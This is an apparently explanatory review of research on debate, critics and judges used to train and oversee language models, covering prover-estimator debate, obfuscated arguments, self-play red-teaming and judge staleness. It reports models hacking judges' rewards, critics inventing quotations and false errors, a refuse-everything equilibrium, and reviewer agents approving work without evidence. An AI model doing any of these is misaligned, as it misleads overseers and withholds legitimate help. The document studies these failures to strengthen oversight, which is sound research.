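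Stronger critiques helped on about half of the ten programming problems, usually because the critic found an input on which the program failed. But a counterexample can persuade the judge even when it contains an error. One problem asked for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For a network with a centre and two neighbours, the submitted formula gave 6. One critique also calculated 6 and found no counterexample, and the judge put the probability that the solution was right at 59 per cent. Another critique gave the correct value as 4, and the probability fell to zero. The correct value is 5, so the second critique was right that the solution was wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong.

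Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, say that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. They give few details of their runs with fixed critics, but three differences could explain the conflict:

1. **Number of critiques.** In the Arcadia Alignment test, a solution's score with an ordinary critic was an average over 50 critiques. In the DeepMind runs, it came from a single critique, so a fixed critic that finds a mistake only occasionally would give a much noisier reward.
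2. **Length of the search.** Selection can only choose among answers that the model already writes. Training can gradually teach the proposer what a fixed critic overlooks and carry that lesson from one problem to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that work on every question, which are the kind that seemed to spread most easily in the DeepMind runs.
3. **Strength of the judge.** The Arcadia Alignment judge had to answer yes or no in a single word, and its critic was a much more capable model. By the standard of Elasky and colleagues, this critic had a lot to offer. The DeepMind judge could reason at length and started out about as good at the problems as the policy. However, letting the judge reason changed little when Arcadia Alignment tried it on the programming problems, so this difference may matter less than the other two.

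A fixed critic therefore looks sufficient for choosing among finished answers, but it is unlikely to remain reliable against a policy that trains for a long time. The evidence about long training is weaker because it comes from preliminary runs. The selection test was small, and at about $500 per question, larger versions would be expensive.

Even when a critic does learn, it may stop improving early. In self-play, a steady win rate can mean that neither player is improving or that both are improving equally. To distinguish these cases, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The proposer kept improving for about the first 40 per cent of training, but the critic for only about the first 25 per cent. After that, neither improved consistently, and they didn't appear to be cycling through the same few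 strategies.

The team then tested whether the critic lacked knowledge or persuasiveness. They froze the proposer and trained the critic using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too noisy to give a clear signal or too resistant to changing its verdict. Either way, better critics alone may not close the remaining gap to training on ground truth.

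### Extra turns for a weaker judge

A proposer that can answer its critic may be able to expose the critic's bluff. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened judge, turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words so that it could seldom solve the problems itself.

With this judge, the policy quickly hacked the reward without a critic. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with one critique. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, whose verdicts had stayed accurate without it.

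The arguments became worse. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read a rebuttal. In one debate, the critic told the judge to scrutinize a correct calculation but didn't identify an error. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge accepted the answer.

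Other experiments disagree about extra turns, partly because they give the last word to different players.

| Experiment | Who speaks last | Effect of the extra turns |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | Proposer | None |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Proposer | More reliable verdicts and higher accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment, code and puzzles | Proposer | Higher accuracy |
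| Arcadia Alignment, formal proofs | Proposer | Lower accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues | Both sides at once | None |
| Competition mathematics with Qwen debaters | Critic | Much less reliable verdicts |

A capable judge that already checks the first critique gains little from more argument. In the successful pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Arnesen and colleagues also found that replies added little to reading comprehension debates, either because the debaters didn't really answer each other or because the judge didn't benefit when they did.

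A weak judge may gain more, but only if the proposer can use the extra turn to correct a false claim. With formal proofs, even a rebuttal from the proposer did harm, raising the proposer's win rate while lowering its accuracy. This suggests that the proposer was persuading the judge to accept bad proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think helped more on those tasks.

### Players told to mislead

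Kenton and colleagues also tried to sabotage the game by prompting the proposer to give a convincing but wrong answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they prompted the critic to push for the wrong verdict too.

At first the proposer often obeyed the instruction to give a wrong answer, though not always skilfully. One solution, which the judge could read, included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than in runs with ordinary prompts but rose during training to about the same peak. By then, the proposer was ignoring the instruction, probably because it could win more easily by solving problems correctly.

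This recovery also happened without a critic, so it comes mainly from the reward for convincing the judge. As in the main experiment, adding the critic raised the peak and reduced the decline afterwards.

By contrast, when the team told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept reporting made-up arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted them. The verdicts were less reliable than with ordinary prompts, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

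A misleading prompt is a mild test because the policy had no lasting tendency to deceive, only an instruction that training could teach it to ignore. The team has not yet tested a model that learned to deceive during earlier training, which might be much harder to correct.

### Why two training experiments point in different directions

The earlier experiment with Qwen debaters also found that debate improved the proposer's answers, but its most striking result was that the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues instead emphasise that debate kept verdicts reliable. Both experiments used competition mathematics and a fixed, weaker judge, and in both the proposer was more accurate than without a critic but less accurate than with ground truth. The critics also learned similar habits. When the DeepMind team let its critic write freely, it came to dominate, as the Qwen critic had.

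Much of the difference in emphasis between the two experiments comes from their runs without a critic. In the DeepMind experiment, that run lasted long enough for accuracy to peak and then fall, so there was a decline that debate could prevent. In the Qwen experiment, every run, including the one without a critic, ended with higher accuracy than it started with. That experiment could therefore reveal little of debate's main advantage, although it ran long enough to expose the critic's main weakness.

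The games also differed in ways that favoured the Qwen critic. It could write several hundred words, while the DeepMind critic was limited to 150, and it spoke last in the four-turn version. It also faced a small, easily swayed judge and a policy that made few real mistakes.

It is harder to explain why accuracy collapsed when the DeepMind critic dominated but kept rising in the Qwen experiment, even as the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The DeepMind critic won almost every debate, which may have left the proposer little to learn from, whereas the Qwen judge may still have accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit, and then with the proposer speaking last, would show how much each rule matters.

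## Do the rules of the game guarantee that honesty wins?

Kenton and colleagues settled on a word limit after unlimited critiques ruined their earlier runs. Theorists have instead looked for rules under which honesty is provably the best strategy. Their proofs concern equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Some debate games have honest equilibria, but the proofs depend on how much the players can compute, and training may not find these equilibria.

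### Settling a long sum by checking one receipt

Suppose a shop has eight receipts, for $12, $7, $30, $5, $9, $14, $20 and $3. They add up to $100, but the proposer claims the total is $110. The judge has time to look at only one receipt. In each round, the proposer splits the disputed total into two parts, and the critic picks the part it thinks is wrong.

| Round | The proposer's claims | The critic disputes |
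|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receipts 1–4 total $54, receipts 5–8 total $56 | Receipts 5–8 |
| 2 | Receipts 5–6 total $23, receipts 7–8 total $33 | Receipts 7–8 |
| 3 | Receipt 7 is for $30, receipt 8 is for $3 | Receipt 7 |

The judge looks at receipt 7, sees $20 and rules against the proposer. Two correct parts can't add up to a wrong total, so when the total is wrong, an honest critic always has a wrong part to dispute. If the proposer had claimed $100 and split it correctly, every receipt would have matched and the critic would have lost. Three rounds are enough for eight receipts, and 20 for about a million.

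Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle much harder questions in this way. They considered a judge limited to calculations whose length grows moderately with the length of the question. Such a judge can answer some questions alone, and can check the answers to others if a model supplies the evidence. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. The debaters play one game, and the judge only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

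The judge may need to do very little work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analysed a version of debate in which the proposer writes out every step of a calculation and the critic points to one error. If the calculation has about a million simple steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to find the step the critic pointed to, and three to check that step's result against its two inputs.

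Both results assume that the critic can find the error. In the sum example, the critic only had to add up the receipts, but on harder questions, finding the error could take far more computation than either debater has.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that when people played the game, mostly on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where it was. They called this an obfuscated argument.

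Their simplest example uses prime numbers, and a small number can stand in for the very large ones that make the problem real. The number 8,633 isn't prime, because it equals 89 × 97. Suppose that neither debater can find those factors, but both have run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime without revealing them. The proposer claims that it is prime anyway. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, so the proposer offers four subclaims:

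1. It has no factor from 2 to 23.
2. It has no factor from 24 to 46.
3. It has no factor from 47 to 69.
4. It has no factor from 70 to 92.

At least one subclaim is false, but the critic can't tell which without finding the factor. If it guesses, the proposer splits the chosen range again. A critic that guesses every time has about a 1 in 91 chance of ending on 89. For a 617-digit number, such as the cryptographic challenge number RSA-2048, the chance is practically zero.

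The critic could instead present a proof that the quick test is reliable. But the proposer can reply that this proof must contain an error somewhere, just as the critic said about the four ranges. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to recognise this trick. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked like honest ones for every question they studied. Their method was to pick a related claim that would be about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer were wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 1 in 1,000, so the debater has almost certainly included a false claim without knowing which one it is.

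Honest arguments were also long and easy to undermine. In one, about 30 claims covered less than half of the full argument, and the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100 and 96 per cent confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

They concluded that when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could check in full or that would still hold despite a few errors. Experts often have good reason to be confident of an answer that they couldn't justify to a layperson in this way, so an honest critic can know that an answer is wrong and still lose.

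### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which the critic no longer has to locate the error. An estimator, which only gives probabilities, replaces the critic. The proposer, which they call the prover, decides where to look. The game works like this:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes.
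2. The proposer states whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These imply a new probability for the original question, and the proposer gains if it differs from the old one in the direction the proposer predicted. If it differs in the other direction, the proposer loses.
4. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the players repeat the process on it.
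5. In the last round, a person judges a simple claim directly, and that verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the proposer's. The proposer also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

In the example of 8,633, the estimator can give "prime" a probability of 0 and each of the four subclaims a probability of 75 per cent. These figures are consistent because exactly one subclaim is false and the estimator considers each equally suspect. Suppose the judge could check a range directly, and the proposer picks one at random and claims that 75 per cent is too low. The proposer gains 0.25 if the range contains no factor, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 otherwise. On average, it gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the factor.

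If the number is instead 8,641, which is prime, all four subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before. It is completely wrong about the number but only 25 percentage points off on each subclaim, so the honest proposer gains 0.25. With 1,000 ranges, the estimator would be off by 0.1 percentage points on each, and the honest proposer would gain almost as little as a dishonest one.

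Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest proposer's argument to be stable. If no subclaim's probability changes by more than ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For the four ranges ρ is 4, and for 1,000 ranges it is 1,000, because one false subclaim overturns the conclusion. An argument from a majority can be much more stable. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the studies in that majority would have to be wrong to overturn it. That gives a ρ of about 4, however many studies there are.

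Brown-Cohen and colleagues then prove two guarantees for a debate that goes *d* levels deep:

- An honest proposer with a stable argument, and the ability to answer every subclaim, earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For any proposer, some estimator can hold its average reward to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small margin. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the proposer.

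Together, these guarantees mean that at equilibrium the proposer answers nearly every question correctly, as long as it has stable arguments. If it has none, the game rejects even its correct answers. Mathematical proofs are likely to have this problem, since a single false step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those steps to a proof-checking program.

The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, so a wrong answer can still win a particular debate. The bound on the estimator's computation grows as 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. A revision has since corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original preprint's definition of stability.

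### Letting the critic reject a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that covers the same class of problems but gives stronger guarantees. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The critic can then either pick a subclaim to examine or win the debate at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

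Suppose the proposer claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support a statistical method, and that 66 do. If the main claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the method. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching a false subclaim, even without knowing which ones are false. If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the method, a single false subclaim could overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The critic can then object that the argument is too sensitive.

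If the debate has three levels, like the one with 66 papers, the critic has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of following the errors all the way down. Repeating the debate about 190 times gives the critic a 95 per cent chance of exposing a false answer at least once. A full search would involve 99³ claims, or almost a million.

In this game, honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses only the judge's verdicts can do substantially better. But a true claim that rests on 50 out of 99 papers still loses, and the proof still assumes that the person judging the last subclaim judges it correctly.

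### Does training find the honest strategy?

Even a sound theorem about equilibria doesn't show that training will reach one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would build it, but each step requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator.

Irving and colleagues also worried in 2018 that both players might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, until one starts lying again and wins. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but the researchers knew of no theory that guarantees it. DeepMind's debate runs were fairly stable, but they used different rules, so they don't test this protocol.

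Guan and Hou were the first to try training models on prover–estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was the right answer. The proposer and estimator were separately trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion weights. Instead of a human judge, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final subclaims several times and decided by majority vote.

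Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator trained in every iteration on its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the checkers' verdict. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. The proposer trained by reinforcement learning only once every five iterations, so it had at most 20 updates. It received a reward for finding subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct final answers, and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

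Neither player learned much in Guan and Hou's experiment, a less dramatic result than the exploited weaknesses and empty messages described in their abstract. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its Brier score fluctuated without clear improvement. The proposer's reward was mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model barely changed. Guan and Hou write that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved much the same.

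Runs with models of three and eight billion weights did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 per cent even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. They attribute it to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach, but their proposer barely changed, so its behaviour can't show which strategies the incentives favour. They acknowledge that their models were small, the debates shallow and the verdicts noisy, and that they didn't control the quality of the subclaims. They also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, which the protocol is meant to handle, and they changed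 the game by training the estimator directly on the checkers' verdicts instead of giving it the opposite of the proposer's reward.

The experiment does show that small models don't easily learn this game, which matters because the guarantees assume competent players. Guan and Hou suggest first making the checkers' verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone, and then training the two together. Training an eight-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days, so a fair test would need much more computing power.

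### Winning by refusing everything

Sometimes the equilibrium itself is the problem. In Self-RedTeam, a method for training safer models, an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful reply, and a defender answers them. One model plays both roles with the same weights. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes the method and proves that at equilibrium the defender's reply to any prompt is safe.

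La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that a defender can meet this standard by refusing everything. In their account of the game, an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and a safe, helpful reply can earn more. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. The table below uses a reward of 1 for a helpful reply.

| Defender's strategy | Reward on a malicious prompt | Reward on a harmless prompt |
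|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | −1 | 1 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only malicious prompts | 0 | 1 |

An attacker whose goal is to minimize the defender's score sends only malicious prompts. Against it, refusing everything scores as high as any other strategy, so the defender can't gain by changing. The attacker can't gain either, because it can't push the score of a defender that always refuses below 0. The result is an equilibrium in which every reply is safe but the model is useless. The ideal defender in the last row also scores 0, because the attacker never sends the harmless prompts that would reveal the difference.

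In practice, half of the prompts that seed Self-RedTeam's training are harmless, and the trained models did not come close to refusing everything. La Malfa and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Self-RedTeam lowered the share of these requests that the models answered by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, with the smallest model falling from 96.0 to 93.2 per cent. On another set of harmless requests, the share hardly changed.

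La Malfa and colleagues also object to the shared weights. When an attack succeeds, training makes that attack more likely but also adjusts the same weights to remove the weakness it exploited. They argue that these updates interfere, which leaves the defender facing a weak attacker. To fix this, they freeze the original model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights.

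The separate attackers were stronger than Self-RedTeam's, succeeding on 35 and 24 per cent of 100 harmful requests against the untrained 3- and 7-billion-weight models, compared with 18 and 9 per cent. The benefit to defenders depended on model size. On one set of adversarial prompts, separate adapters cut the smallest model's harmful replies from 28.2 to 12.2 per cent, while Self-RedTeam cut them only to 23.4 per cent. With the 14-billion-weight model, Self-RedTeam did slightly better, with 11.6 per cent harmful replies compared with 13.1 per cent for separate adapters.

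Interference between the roles may not be the main reason for these differences. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) compares the updates that the two roles would make to shared weights in a larger Qwen model. Their average similarity over 500 episodes was −0.008, on a scale where −1 means directly opposed and 0 means unrelated. The conflict is statistically clear but very small, although small conflicts could add up over a long training run.

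Separate adapters also don't remove the refusal equilibrium, because the reward stays the same, and it isn't clear that they make refusals rarer in practice. La Malfa and colleagues report two different figures for the share of harmless lookalike requests that the 7-billion-weight model with adapters answered. One is 88.4 per cent, slightly lower than with Self-RedTeam, and the other is 91.5 per cent.

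Rewarding the defender for being helpful addresses the problem more directly. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) fills half of each defender training batch with harmless requests and weights helpfulness on those as much as safety on the harmful ones. A defender that refused everything would lose the helpfulness half of its reward. Even so, training stops when the attacker's reward levels off, rather than continuing until the players reach an equilibrium, because further training risks fitting the defender to that attacker's narrow range of tricks.

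Attackers can specialise too. In early experiments for *GPT-Red* (2026), a large self-play project, an attacker trained against a single defender learned to study its opponent and tailor its attacks, and some of those attacks failed against other models. A defender that resists its training partner may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker it hasn't trained against.

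## Should the judge stay fixed or be trained with the models it judges?

A judge that trains with the policy can keep up as the policy changes, but it can also fit that policy too closely, just as an attacker trained against one defender can become too specialised to work on others. It may also drift towards approving whatever the policy writes. Keeping the judge fixed avoids the overfitting, but the policy then moves steadily away from the kinds of answers on which the developers tested the judge.

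A fixed judge can become less reliable as training changes the answers it judges, a problem called judge staleness. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of wrong answers to the jacket question when they state outright that equal percentages cancel, but only 30 per cent when the mistake is in a neat table of figures. If nine in ten wrong answers are of the first kind, the judge's false-positive rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 16 per cent. If training reverses those proportions, the rate rises to 64 per cent. A developer who tested the judge only before training would still think the rate was 16 per cent.

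Training the judge with the models carries the opposite risk, which is harder to detect from within the training loop. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stalls or declines. Google DeepMind avoided this in its debate experiments by keeping the judge fixed, whereas a self-rewarding model is its own judge, so every update changes the judge too.

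### Image generators that score their own pictures

Chen and Pan (2026) compare the two choices most directly in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*. They trained Scale-RAE, a model that both generates images and answers questions about them. It can therefore judge an image from its own internal representation before producing any pixels. The reward was how strongly the model favoured "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt.

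In one version, the judge kept its original weights. In the other, it shared the generator's weights, so each update to the generator also changed the judge. Three separate models built to predict human preferences scored the finished images, but their scores were not used in training.

In both versions, the model's scores for its own images rose while the panel's scores fell. Chen and Pan call this self-verifier capture. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asks for, the model with the fixed judge lost 7.6 points and the one with the shared judge lost 9.4. The images still looked coherent but strayed from their prompts, as when a white truck became a van.

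Chen and Pan also had both judges rank the same pairs of good and bad images throughout training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fixed judge's ranking score stayed at 0.81, while the shared judge's fell to 0.63. Updates meant only to improve the images had also made the shared judge worse at ranking them.

The correlation between the fixed judge's scores and the panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. Chen and Pan tried to refresh the judge over five rounds of 2,000 training steps. Between rounds, they updated the judge on the policy's latest images, using the judge's own verdicts as labels, and then froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly each time, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth.

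A judge's own labels can't correct its errors, so this failure is evidence against retraining a judge on its own verdicts. It doesn't show whether labels from another source would work. The panel's members are also models and may be less reliable on unfamiliar images, but the drop on GenEval suggests that the policy had got worse.

### Locking the judge and checking a sample

Chen and Pan's repair keeps the judge's scores but corrects them with a small number from outside:

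1. The judge changes with the policy for the first 250 steps, so that it adapts to the early changes. They then lock a copy of it, which supplies the reward from that point on.
2. The outside panel scores about one image in 16, and its score replaces the judge's. A second copy of the judge goes on changing with the policy, and the panel looks mainly at images that this copy rates much higher than the locked one does.
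3. The differences between the panel's scores and the judge's are used to adjust the scores of the other images.

The full method also has the locked judge score each image at several levels of added noise, so an image can't succeed by scoring well only in its final form.

| Source of the reward | Images scored from outside | GenEval | DPG-Bench, a second test of prompt-following |
|---|---|---|---|
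| Before training | | 49.5 | 76.9 |
| Locked judge alone | None | 44.9 | 74.5 |
| Locked judge and panel | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 81.3 |
| Panel alone | All | 51.5 | 77.8 |
| Separate vision model alone | All | 56.0 | 79.0 |

Locking the judge removed 89 per cent of the extra damage from sharing weights, but the policy kept exploiting the judge's blind spots. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model didn't solve this either. Quality still fell at settings that allowed learning, and stricter settings mostly prevented learning.

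Training worked less well when the panel scored every image than when it scored one in 16. The panel's own scores rose far more when it scored every image, so the policy may have begun to exploit the panel too. Another possible reason is that the panel rewards attractive images as well as accurate ones, while the two tests mainly measure accuracy.

The full method also worked on Show-o2, a generator with a different design. It raised the GenEval score from 73.0 to 79.2, while the locked judge alone lowered it to 69.4.

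### Does the same happen with text?

Chen and Pan tested only image generators, but Zhou's mathematics experiment showed very similar staleness in text. The frozen original judge accepted far more of the policy's wrong answers after training than before.

There is less evidence that training corrupts a text judge that shares the policy's weights. Zhou's retrained judge accepted wrong answers at about the same rate as the frozen one, but training lasted only two rounds, and a longer run might change the judge more.

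Developers of text models could similarly lock a copy of the judge and send a sample of answers to an outside check. Scoring at several noise levels wouldn't work for text, because it relies on how these generators build images. Finding an outside check is the harder problem. For a report or an essay, the obvious candidate is another language model, but Zhou's policy also fooled judges from other model families that were not used in its training.

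Critics of text can also become outdated. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for three rounds to criticise solutions to mathematics problems, then tested each round's critic on the solutions from every round. The third-round Qwen critic scored 32.5 per cent on second-round solutions but only 24.8 per cent on solutions from its own round. Bao and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which came from the previous round's solutions. However, every critic did worst on the third-round solutions, so the mistakes in those may simply have been harder to spot.

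### Critics that learn from checked answers

Bao and colleagues' solution, called SCOP, trains the critic on the policy's current answers and uses ground truth to decide what counts as a good critique. One model solves a problem, criticises its solution and then writes several corrections. Each part earns its own reward:

- The solution earns 1 if its answer matches the answer key.
- The critique earns the share of the corrections that are right, minus 1 if hand-written rules detect an invented criticism.
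- A correction earns 1 plus a bonus if its answer is right.

Suppose the policy answers $100 to the jacket question. One critique points out that the discount applies to $120, and three of the four corrections reach $96, so the critique gets a reward of 0.75. Another critique complains about the layout, and only one of four corrections reaches $96, so it gets 0.25. An unhelpful critique gets no extra reward for being persuasive, because no judge rates how convincing it is.

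This reward is still a noisy measure of the critique's quality. A vague critique gets the full reward if the policy happens to find its own mistake, and a precise one can get nothing if the policy ignores it.

Across four mathematics tests, SCOP raised average accuracy to 68.8 per cent for a DeepSeek model and 78.4 per cent for a Qwen model. The best earlier method reached 63.4 and 74.8 per cent, respectively. That method trained on critiques collected in rounds, an arrangement that Bao and colleagues expected to go stale. It also differed from SCOP in other ways, so keeping the critic current may account for only part of the gain.

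Learning to solve problems doesn't by itself make a model a good critic. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that alternates between reasoning steps and critiques of those steps. The model caught 31.6 per cent of faulty steps when reinforcement learning rewarded only its answers and format, and 57.3 per cent with a separate reward for its critiques. GPT-5-mini labelled the faulty steps, and its labels matched ground truth about 90 per cent of the time on a sample of final answers. But using the improved critiques as an additional reward for each step brought no reliable gain, so a more accurate critic doesn't necessarily provide a better training signal.

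A similar approach works for agents if the task has an official score. The critic in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains alongside the agent and is prompted to base its advice strictly on that score.

When there is no score or answer key, another judge has to assess the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three ways to do this. The judge can rate the critique alone, compare the answers before and after revision without seeing the critique, or rate the whole sequence of answer, critique and revision. Comparing the answers stops a critique from earning reward just by sounding useful. Rating the whole sequence also accounts for whether the policy acted on the advice. All three rewards are still a model's opinion, so the new judge needs to be assessed too.

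### What developers disclose

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to use tasks with known answers to improve a critic's judgment on tasks without them. Its Kimi K2 model, released in 2025, ranked its own answers to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. Moonshot first used a mixture of preference data to train the model as a critic. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with the policy's latest attempts at tasks whose results a program could check.

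Moonshot reasoned that training the critic on verified results would keep its more subjective judgements grounded as the policy changed. That depends on whether what the critic learns from tasks with checkable answers transfers to subjective ones. For example, a critic that learns from an answer key that a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall doesn't return to the starting value may get better at checking arithmetic in a business report, but it's much less clear that it becomes a better judge of a poem. Kimi K2's test results reflect its whole training process, so they don't show how much the updated critic contributed.

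Moonshot also wrote criteria to block specific kinds of reward hacking. Answers couldn't open by praising the user or explain why they were good. But the company acknowledged that the model could sound more certain than it should, because the criteria also penalised phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favoured a single clear answer. A critic that learns only from tasks with one right answer seems unlikely to correct this, because those tasks rarely reward an answer that leaves a question open.

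The next version extended model judges to coding, search and other agent tasks, in addition to rewards from automatic checks. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot used several alternative sets of criteria to reduce reward hacking and to avoid fitting the policy to one set of preferences. The paper's description of these judges doesn't report how well this worked or mention continuing to update them on verified tasks. Moonshot has since trained a much larger model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), so its methods may have changed again.

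*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models, describes another way to tie judges to something outside the loop. The developers used automatic checks wherever they could, and model judges for qualities such as the style of a report. They adjusted the judges to match the preferences of subject experts, but experts couldn't review every change to a judge's prompt, criteria or underlying model. The developers therefore screened each new version with a test that took less effort, measuring how reliably the judge told answers apart. A judge can pass that test while consistently rating the wrong answers higher, so the developers still treated expert preferences as the standard.

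*Reward Engine* (2026) offers a compromise between a fixed judge and one that keeps learning. Before using a reward, the system tests it on counterexamples. It accepts a repair only if the repaired reward still handles all the earlier cases correctly, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. This prevents the policy from altering its judge during a run and gives developers a record of known failures. A frozen reward can still become outdated during a long run, and the stored cases can't include tricks the policy hasn't discovered yet.

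### When approving without evidence pays

Even perfectly accurate feedback can teach a reviewer to stop checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that each completed a task and then reviewed the other's work. Reviewers were supposed to accept work only after receiving its complete log, and otherwise reject it. In the main test, messages were too short to carry the log, so a reviewer that followed the rule had to reject everything. After each verdict, the agents were told whether it matched the truth.

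Suppose the work is right with probability *p* and a verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth. Without the log, approving earns 10*p* on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*), so approving earns more whenever *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.7, approving earns 7 points and rejecting earns 3. A reviewer that could see the log and judge it perfectly would earn 10, so the incentive to approve without checking arises when checking is impossible, unreliable or takes too much effort. Wrong work then passes as easily as right work, so the reviewer's approval carries no information.

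An obvious remedy is an extra penalty, λ, for approving wrong work. If other mistakes cost 1 and correct verdicts earn 1, blind approval still pays unless

λ > (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.7, the penalty must exceed about 2.7. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, where agents were right 87 per cent of the time, it would have to exceed about 11. A penalty that works early in training can therefore fail as the policy improves. The table shows the average reward for a reviewer without the log.

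| Reward rule | Approve, *p* = 0.7 | Reject, *p* = 0.7 | Approve, *p* = 0.87 | Reject, *p* = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the truth | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| Match the truth, with λ = 3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.35 | −0.74 |
| Show evidence | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last row shows Luo and colleagues' remedy. A program checks whether the full log reached the reviewer. If the log didn't arrive, approving earns −1 and rejecting earns 0, whether or not the work was right. If it did, a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. Without the log, the reviewer therefore always scores higher by rejecting than by approving, and it scores higher still by obtaining the log and judging correctly.

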